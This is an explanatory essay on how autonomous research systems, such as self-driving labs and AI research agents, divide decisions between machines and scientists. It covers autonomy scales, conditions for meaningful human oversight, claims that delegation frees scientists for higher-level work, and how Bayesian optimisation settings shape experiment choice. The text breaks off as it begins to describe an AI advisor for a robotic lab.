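# Keeping Scientists Meaningfully in the Loop When Research Systems Make the Routine Decisions

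## What autonomous research systems decide, and what "in the loop" means

An autonomous research system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out research steps without a person approving each one. There are two main kinds. A self-driving laboratory is a robotic laboratory in which software uses each result to choose the next experiment. A research agent is a program built on a language model (the type of AI that produces text and computer code) that plans and carries out research tasks such as coding, analysis and writing. Its makers often call it an "AI scientist". The two overlap, since some laboratories now connect agents to physical instruments. The idea is older than language models. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026) describes the "robot scientist" Adam, whose design dates from 2004. Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them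 with its own robotics, and in 2009 its makers reported discoveries that manual experiments confirmed.

People who build these systems say that handing over repetitive choices frees scientists to work at a higher level. Critics reply that scientists who stop handling the details lose the understanding they need to direct or check the work. Judging between these views requires knowing which choices the system now makes and what is left to the scientist.

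### The decisions in one research cycle

*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025), a review in Royal Society Open Science, describes the scientific method as a cycle. Researchers ask a question, form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it and analyse the data, and the result prompts the next question. Every stage involves decisions, and a machine can make some of them while a person makes others.

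A recent experiment at the University of Toronto shows one such division. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) connected a research agent to an instrument that separates chemical mixtures and identifies molecules by their mass. The aim was to find which oxidant, and how much of it, produces the most azo dye from the chemical p-toluidine. The reactions took place in 28 small wells on a plastic plate.

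| Stage | Typical decisions | Who took them in Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What to study, what counts as success, how much to spend | The researcher gave the requirements; the agent drafted the objective, the metric and the limits; the researcher approved them |
| Hypothesis | Which explanations or candidates deserve a test | The agent proposed six oxidant systems from those in the laboratory; chemists reviewed them |
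| Experiment design | Amounts, controls, number of repeats, method of analysis | The agent proposed four amounts of each oxidant plus four control wells; people settled the design |
| Execution | How to prepare samples, how to set and run the instrument | People prepared the plate; the agent submitted samples for measurement |
| Analysis | Which data to trust, what a signal means, how certain the result is | The agent identified the dye and ranked the oxidants; three chemists checked the identification |
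| Next step | Repeat, try something new, stop, or change the question | The agent chose the order and the repeats; the researcher decided to measure every well |

Some of these decisions matter much more than others. Measuring wells in a poor order would have wasted some instrument time, but a poor metric would have given the wrong answer. Chemists often track conversion, the share of the starting material that a reaction uses up. Two of the oxidant systems used up nearly all of the starting material but made far less dye than potassium permanganate, the eventual winner. Liu and colleagues point out that conversion alone would have led to the wrong conditions.

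### Levels of autonomy

Most authors describe the handover with a numbered scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The car industry later adopted six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (Beal and Rogers, 2020) applies those levels to the laboratory, with the investigator as the driver and the laboratory equipment as the vehicle.

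Beal and Rogers also distinguish automation, in which a machine takes over an action from a person, from autonomy, which is automation that copes independently with a complex, open environment. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) gives the example of a robot that changes samples a hundred times a second but has no autonomy if it follows a fixed script.

Tobias and Wahab's version has five levels. The account of the scientist's work below combines their description with that of Beal and Rogers.

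| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted operation | Helps with single laboratory tasks | Sets up each task, plans the experiment and interprets the data | Liquid-handling robots, data-analysis software |
| 2. Partial autonomy | Takes over at least one intellectual task, such as drafting a protocol | Directs the experiment and joins the stages together | Aquarium, a workflow planner |
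| 3. Conditional autonomy | Runs whole cycles and interprets routine analyses | Supplies the hypotheses, deals with anomalies, looks at finished batches | A mobile robot chemist that ran 688 experiments in eight days |
| 4. High autonomy | Writes protocols, runs them, draws conclusions and adjusts the hypotheses | Provides the initial hypotheses, goals and plans | Adam; Eve, its successor in drug screening |
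| 5. Full autonomy | Carries out the entire scientific method | Sets high-level goals, restocks and maintains the equipment, receives the results | None as of July 2025 |

The scientist's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, a person takes part in every experiment and will notice many things without looking for them. From Level 3 on, the person mostly sees what the system reports, so if the software misses an anomaly, perhaps nobody will notice it.

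The same level number can mean different things on different autonomy scales, so a reader told that a laboratory is "Level 4" still has to ask who interprets the results. At Level 4, Beal and Rogers have a human interpret the data against the goals and adjust the plans, while Tobias and Wahab give both jobs to the machine. Fox and Martens place closing the experimental loop at Level 4, one level higher than the other two scales do. Tobias and Wahab rate the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders, at Level 4, while Le Houx rates it at Level 5.

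A high level of autonomy doesn't imply good science either. King (2026), the leader of the Adam project, insists in the survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* on reporting autonomy separately from capability and reliability, because a fully autonomous system may produce trivial or incorrect work. It is more useful to ask who sets the boundaries than what the overall level is. Tobias and Wahab also present a second scale that grades software and hardware separately. Its software half distinguishes the search space (all the variables and values an experiment may use) from the selection of experiments within it. A person sets the search space in every software grade except the top one, so the computer can pick thousands of experiments while a human still decides what kind of experiment is possible.

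Research agents have their own autonomy scales. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses one that runs from L0 (research by humans alone) to L4 (research by AI alone), and places several well-known agents at L2, where the AI does the work and a human verifies it. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a mathematical AI model, nine members of the development team rated how independently AI had worked on eleven kinds of task. The team settled on the fourth of five levels for running and monitoring experiments, but only the second for designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm. These ratings are the developers' own impressions, but they suggest that autonomy is better described task by task than by a single grade for a whole system.

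Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, offer a simpler scale for laboratories, which turns on where a person physically has to step in:

- In a piecewise system, a scientist carries the data to the algorithm and carries the algorithm's choice back to the bench.
- In a semi-closed loop, the algorithm and the equipment communicate directly, but someone still takes measurements or resets the apparatus between rounds.
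- In a closed loop, the system runs, resets, measures, analyses and selects without any human help.

They also describe a self-motivated system, which would set its own scientific objectives, but they knew of none in early 2024. Closed-loop systems produce far more data than piecewise ones. But in a piecewise system, the scientist who transfers the data can filter out mistaken conditions and correct faults as they arise, a modest advantage that bears on the critics' worry. In a closed loop, someone has to arrange for these checks deliberately.

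### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's position relative to the running system. With a human in the loop, the system waits at set points for a person's decision. With a human on the loop, it proceeds by itself while a person watches and may intervene. With the human out of the loop, it acts alone, with at most occasional guidance. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of instructions for running software agents repeatedly. It found a human approval step in 36 percent of them, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial or external, or that affected software already in use.

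The same system can occupy more than one position. The research agent in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) has three modes. In "co-pilot" mode, scientists accept or revise both its new objectives and its analyses. In "semi-pilot" mode, they only comment on the analyses. In "autopilot" mode, the agent requests no input from them.

The researcher's position can also change during one experiment. In Toronto the researcher was in the loop at the start. The agent could not submit samples until the researcher had switched it on, and the software blocked it when it tried too early. It made 11 single measurements before the main campaign, which could begin only once the researcher had approved the campaign's limits. After that, the researcher was on the loop, free to stop the work at any time. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher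 lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

Setting limits beforehand is arguably a form of involvement. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) places it alongside live monitoring and periodic audit, because reacting to an agent's actions one by one reaches a structural limit. But setting limits beforehand relies heavily on the person's foresight. About twenty minutes after approving the Toronto campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the stored record, outside the approval procedure.

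### What makes a person's place meaningful

Putting a person in the loop does not guarantee meaningful oversight. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when people approve everything as a formality, banking software is more autonomous in practice than its official description suggests. The same is true of research systems in laboratories. To have a meaningful role, a person needs the authority to change the outcome, information about what is happening, the competence to judge it, and enough time to do so.

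These conditions rearrange two broader accounts of human oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs causal power over the system, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of the remedies), self-control and fitting intentions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, break oversight into more practical questions, including whether the right information is available, whether the overseer can notice and interpret it, and whether an intervention is feasible in the circumstances. European law already imposes duties regarding human oversight of high-risk AI.

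A person has authority over a system only if their interventions take effect. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases where they don't, such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which nobody acts on the person's objections. The person must also be able to intervene in time. If an agent asks only after it has taken an irreversible step, the person has been notified but has no control, in the terms of *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

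Information and competence are both part of epistemic access, but they should be treated separately because they fail for different reasons. Better displays can supply missing information, but they do little for a scientist who never learned to read the data or has forgotten how. Time limits both. Gaube and colleagues note that people miss warning signs when a display gives them too little time, and that the delay between a sign and the failure it predicts may determine whether anyone can still intervene.

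The remaining requirements, self-control and fitting intentions, are easier to assume in scientists, who normally want their results to be right. But Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. Both accounts also define effective oversight by the risks it reduces. That definition is too narrow for scientists, because directing research includes noticing odd results that are harmless but interesting.

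A variation on the Toronto experiment shows how a person can have authority over a system without the information, expertise or time to catch its errors. In some of the weakest wells, the agent found an impurity hidden under the dye's signal because the ratio of isotopes did not fit a molecule with 14 carbon atoms, so it reported those yields as upper bounds. Suppose the agent had missed this, and the person holding the stop control was a new student whose screen showed only whether the campaign was running. The student could halt everything at once but would not catch the error, because they would see no spectra, could not interpret an isotope ratio anyway, and might have only five minutes between classes to go through sixteen results.

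The actual researcher was much better placed, with a shared workspace showing the results and a history of the agent's actions. The published record does not show whether anyone was reading it during those eight and a half hours, because a message log does not measure attention. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody used the emergency stop or the ordinary stop control during the campaign, so the authority to stop it was untested too.

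### What counts as a routine decision

No scientist could meet all four conditions for every choice an autonomous system makes, and there would be little point in building one if they had to, so scientists usually delegate the routine decisions. A routine decision is a choice that a system makes often, within limits already set, and whose errors are easy to detect and reverse. Delegating such decisions is worthwhile because they are frequent, and tolerable because their errors can be caught and undone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses similar tests for when an agent should stop and ask, and adds cost, the reach of the action, the agent's confidence, and whether it has done the same thing before in that setting.

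Choosing which well to measure next closely fits the definition, because the Toronto agent did it repeatedly, each choice left a record, and a bad choice wasted only one measurement. Choosing the metric does not fit, because it is done once and an error in it distorts every later comparison.

The label can still be wrong, often because a practical instruction contains a scientific choice. King quotes a yeast protocol with the instruction to "incubate with shaking overnight at 30 °C". Overnight could mean 12 hours or 24, and shaking could mean 20 revolutions a minute or 400. Different readings can leave the cells in different physiological states and change the result. The person or system that chooses those numbers is making an experimental decision, which may be hard to spot afterwards if the record contains only the word "overnight".

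Settings that look administrative, such as the measurement budget, may also change an agent's search strategy. When Liu and colleagues reran their agent on stored data with a tight budget, it typically measured the best well on about its seventh attempt. With a budget large enough for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well on its 21st attempt. This is weak evidence because they ran the agent only once with the larger budget.

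A choice may also stop being routine halfway through. *NORA* (2026), which describes a research agent for geographical data, warns that after a failed download or a code crash the agent may look for other data, change the method of analysis or even reframe the research question. Looking for other data seems like a repair, but reframing the question replaces the study with a different one, and the agent may get from one to the other without crossing any limit that a person thought to set.

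Finally, detectability depends on who is looking. The Toronto agent excluded one well from its dye measurements because the instrument had drawn a poor sample. A chemist with the raw data open can check this exclusion quickly, but someone who sees only the final ranking would find it nearly impossible. For that person, the decision no longer meets the definition.

How people apply the label also affects how autonomous a system appears. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes to measure human involvement as

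R = N(gate) / N(decision),

where N(gate) is the number of points at which a person must decide and N(decision) is the number of consequential decisions in the whole workflow. The Toronto campaign had two compulsory gates, the approval of the limits and the switching on of the agent, followed by 20 measurements. If each measurement counts as consequential, the rate is 2 out of 22, or about 9 percent. If the measurements are all routine, the rate is 2 out of 2, and the same experiment appears to be entirely under human control.

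## The argument that delegation lets scientists work at a higher level

Part of the case for handing routine decisions to machines concerns speed and cost. The rest concerns the scientists themselves, who are supposed to end up with better work to do. That argument has four steps:

1. Routine choices, and the manual work that goes with them, take up much of a scientist's time.
2. Machines can now handle them well enough.
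3. Scientists will spend the time they save on goals, hypotheses and interpretation.
4. Science therefore gains, and scientists stay in charge of it.

The last step joins two conclusions, but one could be true without the other, because a laboratory might discover more while its scientists understood less of what it was doing.

### Who makes the argument

*What is an autonomous lab?* makes this argument most fully. In it, Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds robotic biology laboratories, argues for laboratories that are "programmable at the level of scientific intent". A scientist would ask how an enzyme behaves across a range of conditions, and software would work out which pipette tip goes where. People would leave the bench and spend more time defining problems, inventing concepts, interpreting ambiguous data and weighing risks. Ginkgo compares the pipette to the slide rule, and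 adds that engineering jobs multiplied once computers replaced slide rules.

University researchers make the same case. Milad Abolhasani, a chemical engineer at North Carolina State University, said in the university's 2025 interview *Could Self-Driving Labs Lead to a New Era of Scientific Research?* that self-driving laboratories let researchers "focus on higher-order scientific questions and creativity". Coley, who builds such systems at MIT, is more cautious than most in the Daedalus article *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (2026). Coley expects that scientists would be free to concentrate on "the goals, priors, and ethics of scientific inquiry" (priors are what one believes before seeing the data), but only if laboratories first learn to make the molecules that AI designs. Coley describes the best of today's laboratories as "fenced-in explorers" that can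 test only what their equipment allows.

*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the newest version of the argument, goes further. It presents a system that designs and configures its own laboratory from a scientific goal, so researchers specify objectives instead of programming devices. But someone can accept the argument and still want people in the laboratory. Le Houx hopes to raise the researcher "from machine operator to experimental architect", yet rejects full autonomy for shared national facilities, where failures are expensive and every user's experiment is different.

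Several of these people have a stake in the answer. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, said the company sells robotic carts, charges a subscription for each one, and eventually wants to sell the chemicals too. Ginkgo had just sold 97 carts to the US Department of Energy. Abolhasani and his co-authors are asking governments and industry to invest in their field, and one of them advises a company mentioned in their article. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence from people who only use the machines.

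Ginkgo cites a survey by Hung and colleagues in which most experimental materials researchers wanted to automate the slowest steps of their work, and more than a quarter would have been comfortable automating all of it. People who answer a survey about automation may favor it more than their colleagues do. Still, the first step of the argument is probably the safest. Kelly describes his own doctorate as five years of moving liquids by hand, and few biologists would find that implausible.

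### The comparison with programming languages

Kelly likens building and testing a piece of DNA to compiling and debugging code. Early programmers wrote machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor carries out. Later programmers wrote in languages closer to ordinary notation, and a program called a compiler produced the machine code for them. Few programmers now read machine code, yet their software has become far more ambitious and nobody thinks they have lost control of it. On this view, a scientist no more needs to know how a robot moves liquids than a programmer needs to know how a processor moves numbers.

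Programmers can ignore the layers beneath their code because the processor's maker specifies exactly what each instruction does, and the processor then does it billions of times without a mistake. Compiler bugs are so rare that a programmer whose program fails is nearly always right to look for the fault in their own code. A scientist whose experiment fails can't assume that the hypothesis was wrong, because something may have happened to the sample.

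Laboratory procedures are much less well specified. Coley compares AI-generated recipes to the classroom exercise in which children write instructions for a robot to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Kelly points out that a person pipetting a syrupy liquid watches it and adjusts their thumb pressure without thinking. He says "you can't compile out" what goes wrong in such edge cases, which is a large concession because he uses the compiler comparison himself.

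Ginkgo's own experiment with OpenAI shows how far the comparison holds and where it fails. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab* (2026), Smith, Wong and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 design recipes for making a protein in liquid from broken-open cells. Ginkgo's robots mixed the recipes and measured the yield. After six rounds in six months, one fluorescent test protein cost $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe. GPT-5 described each plate of 384 small wells in a data file, which Smith and colleagues call a "convenient abstraction" between the model's designs and the laboratory's physical work.

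The file kept most bad designs away from the robots. Software checked every plate against rules on volumes, controls and available chemicals, and the team requested twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail. The team found fundamental design flaws in only two of the 480 plates that ran in the six rounds. In one, GPT-5 had made a unit conversion error, and every well contained only two sugars.

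The lab work gave more trouble. In the first round, the standard deviation across repeats of some recipes was more than 40 percent of the mean. GPT-5's notebook entries included criticism of this variation, but Ginkgo's staff had to deal with it. They tested stock solutions by hand, diluted some so that the dispenser could measure them accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical variation fell to 17 percent.

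Even details that look purely practical affected the results, whereas a programmer almost never needs to know which batch of chips ran the code. The recipe with the lowest cost yielded 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates, probably because the liquid gets less oxygen there. Reactions meant to last 20 hours sometimes ran for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. GPT-5 received the actual times only from the fourth round on, together with liquid-handling errors and the batch numbers of the chemicals. Performance jumped in that round, but the team had also given the model internet access and a rival group's paper, and had improved the DNA and the cell extract, so nobody can say how much the extra laboratory data contributed.

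Two further differences make faults in the lower layer harder to tolerate. *UniLabOS* (2025), which presents an operating system for laboratories, says that the link between physical events and the resulting data is often weak or broken, so a scientist may have no record to help trace a fault. King observes that a false sentence is merely undesirable, whereas a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard.

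Defenders can reply that engineers made compilers reliable by fixing one bug after another, and that laboratories can do the same. Kelly describes how Ginkgo's scientists, who were experts at the bench, twice sent sealed plates to a pipetting robot, and the pipette stuck in the seal. He now wants scientists to write their protocols in ordinary language and have a language model translate them, using a file of instructions that staff update after each mistake. This should work well for errors that somebody notices and that recur in the same form. It works best when the procedure stays fixed, as it largely did in Ginkgo's work with GPT-5, where staff wrote all the robot protocols and let the model vary only the recipes. The comparison with programming therefore suits an established assay much better than a new kind of experiment, and new experiments are a large part of research.

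### The comparison with a senior scientist

The head of a laboratory may be a better model for scientists who delegate routine decisions. Many professors have not done bench work in years, but they choose the questions, read the results and argue with their students, and they are still seen as directing the research. In the interview *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs* (Buntz, 2026), Shetty describes a similar arrangement, a team of people and AI agents with different specialities. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva expects research to move from hands-on work to "high-level orchestration".

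This comparison has an advantage over the first because it doesn't require a lower layer that rarely fails. Professors know that students contaminate samples and mislabel tubes, and they supervise accordingly. They can do this largely because they once made the same mistakes. The 2025 report *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* concludes that automated experimentation makes hands-on experience "even more" necessary, since users need an intuition for how experiments go wrong.

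Expertise matters in purely theoretical work too. In *Position*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) describe a complexity theorist who used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem. The model drafted a plan and a manuscript, then expanded the proofs over eight exchanges. The theorist noticed that important earlier work was missing and corrected a false assumption in a lemma. Emami and colleagues think that without such an expert, the same process would probably have failed or produced a misleading paper.

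The comparison with a senior scientist supports delegation by people who already have the experience. It gives little support for delegation by their successors, who might never do the work that taught the professor what to look for. Short periods at the bench or practice on simulated failures might be enough, but the comparison gives no reason to think so. The wider question of deskilling, the loss of an ability or the failure to acquire it, depends on other evidence. Students also do more than carry out instructions. They can bring the professor a puzzling result that nobody asked about, and may one day run the laboratory.

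### Where the freed time goes

The third step of the argument is a prediction about how people will use their time, and direct evidence for it is scarce. In NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, Shetty says she used to rush the design of an experiment to get to the pipetting. Now she spends longer on the design, and the robot does the experiment overnight. Her account fits the prediction, but it is only one person's, and her company sells the robots.

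Shetty is also one of the two corresponding authors of the GPT-5 study, which ends with the prediction that autonomous laboratories will free scientists for "harder and more fulfilling work than designing and executing experiments". Design is part of the burden here, whereas in the first account it is the rewarding work that automation makes room for. "A higher level" seems to mean whatever the machine doesn't yet do. If so, scientists can't learn from the argument which decisions they will keep.

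The division of labour in that study partly reversed the one Ginkgo advertises. GPT-5 interpreted the data and proposed the next hypotheses, while the people in the laboratory mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials. The Toronto chemists likewise prepared their plate by hand while the agent analysed it. Ginkgo's staff also did skilled work, such as choosing the objective, fixing the unreliable solutions and making better cell extract. But much of the work would have disappointed a scientist who hoped to trade pipetting for interpretation.

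Supervision also takes time. Latysheva imagines starting the day by reviewing what her agents did overnight. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that a laboratory that reports only its unattended hours can hide the human work of building the apparatus, curating the data and confirming results by hand. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth borrows a comparison to adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. If checking is what slows research down, faster experiments will only add to the backlog of unchecked results.

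Employers may also prefer to save money rather than give scientists more time to think. Kelly's sales pitch includes lower spending on laboratory space and people, whereas his company insists in its essay that autonomy is not about replacing scientists. Both could be true if cheaper experiments lead to many more experiments, as the slide-rule comparison suggests. But if a company cuts a post, it also loses the hours that person could have spent on hypotheses.

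A widely cited study that appeared to measure this shift directly can't be used as evidence on either side, because MIT has disavowed it. In November 2024 an economics student at MIT posted the study as a preprint about scientists at a large American company who had received an AI tool for discovering materials. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the company had more than 1,000 researchers, and the preprint reported that teams using the tool produced 44 percent more. It also purported to show scientists moving from generating ideas to judging the tool's suggestions. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, the economists whom the preprint acknowledged,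 added that nobody should rely on its findings. Later articles that rest on the study lose that support as well.

The largest remaining study is of publications rather than working hours. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI. It scored 0.875 against human experts' labels on F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

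The results look excellent for individual scientists. Those who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an expected 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 for those who didn't.

For science as a whole the picture was less cheerful. Hao and colleagues gave every paper a position in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how much ground a batch of papers covered:

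KE = max ‖p(i) − c‖

KE is the "knowledge extent", p(i) is the position of paper i, and c is the average position of the batch. The median KE was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers than for others. A single unusual paper can determine a batch's KE, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a separate measure of how evenly papers spread across topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

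Hao and colleagues found that AI users' work was concentrated in areas where data were already plentiful. If these scientists were spending the time they saved on new questions, one would expect their work to spread out. The study also found fewer junior scientists on teams that used AI, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 on teams that did not. The difference for established scientists was smaller, 3.58 compared with 4.01. Having fewer junior scientists is a problem for the senior-scientist comparison, which depends on a supply of people learning the work.

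All of this is indirect evidence about autonomous research systems. Most of the AI in the sample was conventional machine learning for analysing data, and few of these scientists had a machine choosing their experiments. The classifier also misses any AI use that isn't evident from a paper's title or abstract. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found the individual advantages, but they acknowledge they can't fully establish cause and effect.

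AI's effect on which topics scientists study may depend on what the AI supplies. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In July 2021 researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. Basic research then shifted towards neglected proteins, with work on those that had previously lacked any structure rising by 15 to 40 percent relative to work on those that had one. But biologists kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, using the predictions to help, so the tool does not appear to have freed them from laboratory work.

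The two studies are compatible if scientists tend to work where data is available. Ordinary AI tools need data and so draw people to crowded fields, whereas AlphaFold provided data where there had been none. Self-driving laboratories also produce new data, which gives some reason to expect the better result, as with AlphaFold, but only for experiments that robots can perform.

### Can scientists choose what to keep?

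The author of an essay in Chemistry World remembers mixing pigments at the bench, which was so messy that handing it to a robot would have been a relief. The plan would have been to spend the time studying the results and deciding what to try next. The author now thinks it "naïve" to expect automation to take the work people dislike and leave them the rest. In a closed loop, the algorithm does those jobs too. (The essay ends by recommending webinars from JMP, which sells statistical software for designing experiments, so this critic has something to sell as well.)

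The GPT-5 study supports this, since it automated interpretation before the loading of reagents. The best reply is that people can deliberately reserve decisions for themselves. The essay itself suggests some, such as how to compromise between competing objectives, when to abandon a project, and whether it is safe to follow promising data to higher temperatures. Liu and colleagues in Toronto did this in their software, which kept the agent from changing the campaign's limits or accessing the instrument directly. A laboratory could instead reserve interpretation for its scientists, but the instrument would sometimes stand idle while they thought, and it is unclear whether laboratories competing on speed would accept that.

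Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University argues in Newsday that building autonomous systems and then asking for humans in the loop "frames us as an add-on rather than the core". Hosseini would prefer "AI in the loop", with people doing the science and AI checking and strengthening it. Hosseini also doubts the promised savings, because they often leave out the continuing cost of paying people to oversee the machines and verify what they produce.

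One reply is that Hosseini's alternative would sacrifice a lot. Smith and colleagues tested about 36,000 recipes in six months, and are probably right that people working by hand could not have done so. The stronger reply is that a person's standing depends on what they can decide, whatever the arrangement is called. The Toronto researcher still decided the experiment's purpose and limits, so the agent was arguably the add-on there.

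Hosseini's description is more accurate for research agents that work entirely in software. Emami and colleagues reviewed these systems and found that in most of them, people supervise by setting the scope, auditing and approving. In the largest group, the scientist supplies a question at the start, evaluates the finished output, and has no planned role in between.

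## How a self-driving laboratory picks its next experiment, and when it calls a scientist

In a self-driving laboratory, a few settings that someone enters before the first experiment shape every later choice, because of how most of these laboratories choose experiments. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, say the most widely used method is Bayesian optimisation. It suits problems in which each test is expensive. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, say a typical materials problem has 5 to 15 variables, such as ingredient ratios and processing temperatures, and each round of tests takes days to weeks. A laboratory can therefore try only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

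### How Bayesian optimisation works

The laboratory first runs a few experiments, either at random or on an expert's advice. The software then repeats four steps:

1. A statistical model predicts the result of each candidate experiment and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.
2. A scoring rule combines the prediction and the uncertainty into one number, and the software ranks the candidates by it.
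3. The laboratory runs the candidate with the highest score.
4. The software adds the result to its data and updates the model.

The model is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts each result from past experiments, giving most weight to those run under similar conditions. Its uncertainty is small near conditions the laboratory has tested and grows with distance from them. The model allows for random noise in the measurements but otherwise treats them as correct, so if the analysis software misidentifies a product, the search moves toward the wrong conditions.

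One common scoring rule is the upper confidence bound:

score = μ + κσ

Here μ (mu) is the predicted result for a candidate, and σ (sigma) is the uncertainty of that prediction, expressed as a standard deviation in the same units as μ. The weight κ (kappa), which is zero or higher, determines how much the uncertainty counts in the candidate's favour. The rule assumes that higher results are better.

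Rewarding uncertainty is useful because an uncertain candidate could turn out much better than predicted, and testing it improves the model where the model is weakest. The higher κ is, the more the laboratory tests unfamiliar candidates instead of refining what already works.

Suppose a laboratory is searching for the recipe with the highest yield and has two candidates left. Candidate A resembles recipes the laboratory has already tested, and candidate B is less similar to them.

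| Candidate | μ | σ | Score with κ = 0.5 | Score with κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.575 | 0.80 |

With κ = 0.5 the system picks A, and with κ = 2 it picks B. (They tie at κ = 1.) The data and the model are the same in both cases, so κ alone determines which experiment the robots run.

κ also affects which experiments come later. Suppose that κ is 2, the laboratory runs B, and the yield is only 0.52, now known to within 0.02. B's score drops to 0.56 and the laboratory turns to A, having used one experiment on B. If κ is 0.5, the laboratory runs A first. If A yields 0.60 as predicted, again known to within 0.02, its score is 0.61, still higher than B's 0.575. The laboratory will probably go on testing recipes close to A and might never try B, even if B's true yield were 0.75.

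An unsuitable κ tilts every choice between experiments like A and B in the same direction, but each choice looks routine, and the record will show only a series of sensible experiments. *Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2023) writes κ as the square root of a parameter β, which it calls "user-specified". The user may not have given it much thought. Yu and colleagues suggest that beginners choose software with the strategy already configured, in which case the software developer made the decision.

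### What people still fix, and how it goes wrong

*Sample-efficient parameter exploration of the powder film drying process*, a 2022 study that searched five variables in 40 experiments, concludes that people were needed only to set the search space and to analyse the results at the end. That sounds like a small role, but the settings carry most of the expert knowledge in the system. According to *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026), such knowledge usually enters only indirectly, through fixed bounds, hand-designed variables and search spaces that someone has curated. People typically fix five things, and an error in any of them can go unnoticed:

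- The objective is the quantity that the software tries to raise or lower. Canty, Bennett and colleagues, in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, point out that a goal such as sustainability must first become something measurable, like a toxicity score or the amount of waste. When an objective combines several related properties, the search may concentrate on some and neglect the rest. A quick measurement that stands in for a slow one may also stop tracking it as the search reaches new materials. In all these cases the score can keep rising.
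- The search space may leave out the best conditions. If the best temperature lies above the permitted range, the campaign will simply report the best temperature inside it. Many experiments at the edge of the range might seem to give a warning. But Weichert, Ernis and colleagues (2025), in *When Less is More*, note that the method tends to oversample the edges anyway, because the model is most uncertain there.
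- Constraints exclude candidates that are dangerous, impossible or useless. Yu and colleagues describe an antibody-design system that searches only near antibodies already known to be practical to develop. This avoids many dead ends. It would also exclude a good antibody of an unfamiliar type, and no result would reveal the omission.
- The weight κ can be too low, so that the search settles on the first good region, or too high, so that it spends the budget on poor candidates. The loss is invisible unless someone repeats the campaign with another value.
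- The stopping rule usually ends the campaign when it reaches its target or exhausts its budget. If the rule instead ends it when results level off, the laboratory may stop at a minor peak, because a plateau there looks the same as one at the true optimum.

Some of this setup may also be automated. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) presents an agent that turns a stated objective into an optimisation campaign. A scientist using it would still choose the goal, but might not know which bounds and weights the agent had derived from it.

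### An advisor that prompts the scientists

People usually choose these settings before the campaign, when they know least about the problem. In a December 2025 paper in Nature Chemical Engineering, Dai and colleagues described a way to revisit them while the experiments are running. The team, led by Jie Xu of Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago, added an "AI advisor" to Polybot, a robotic laboratory at Argonne.

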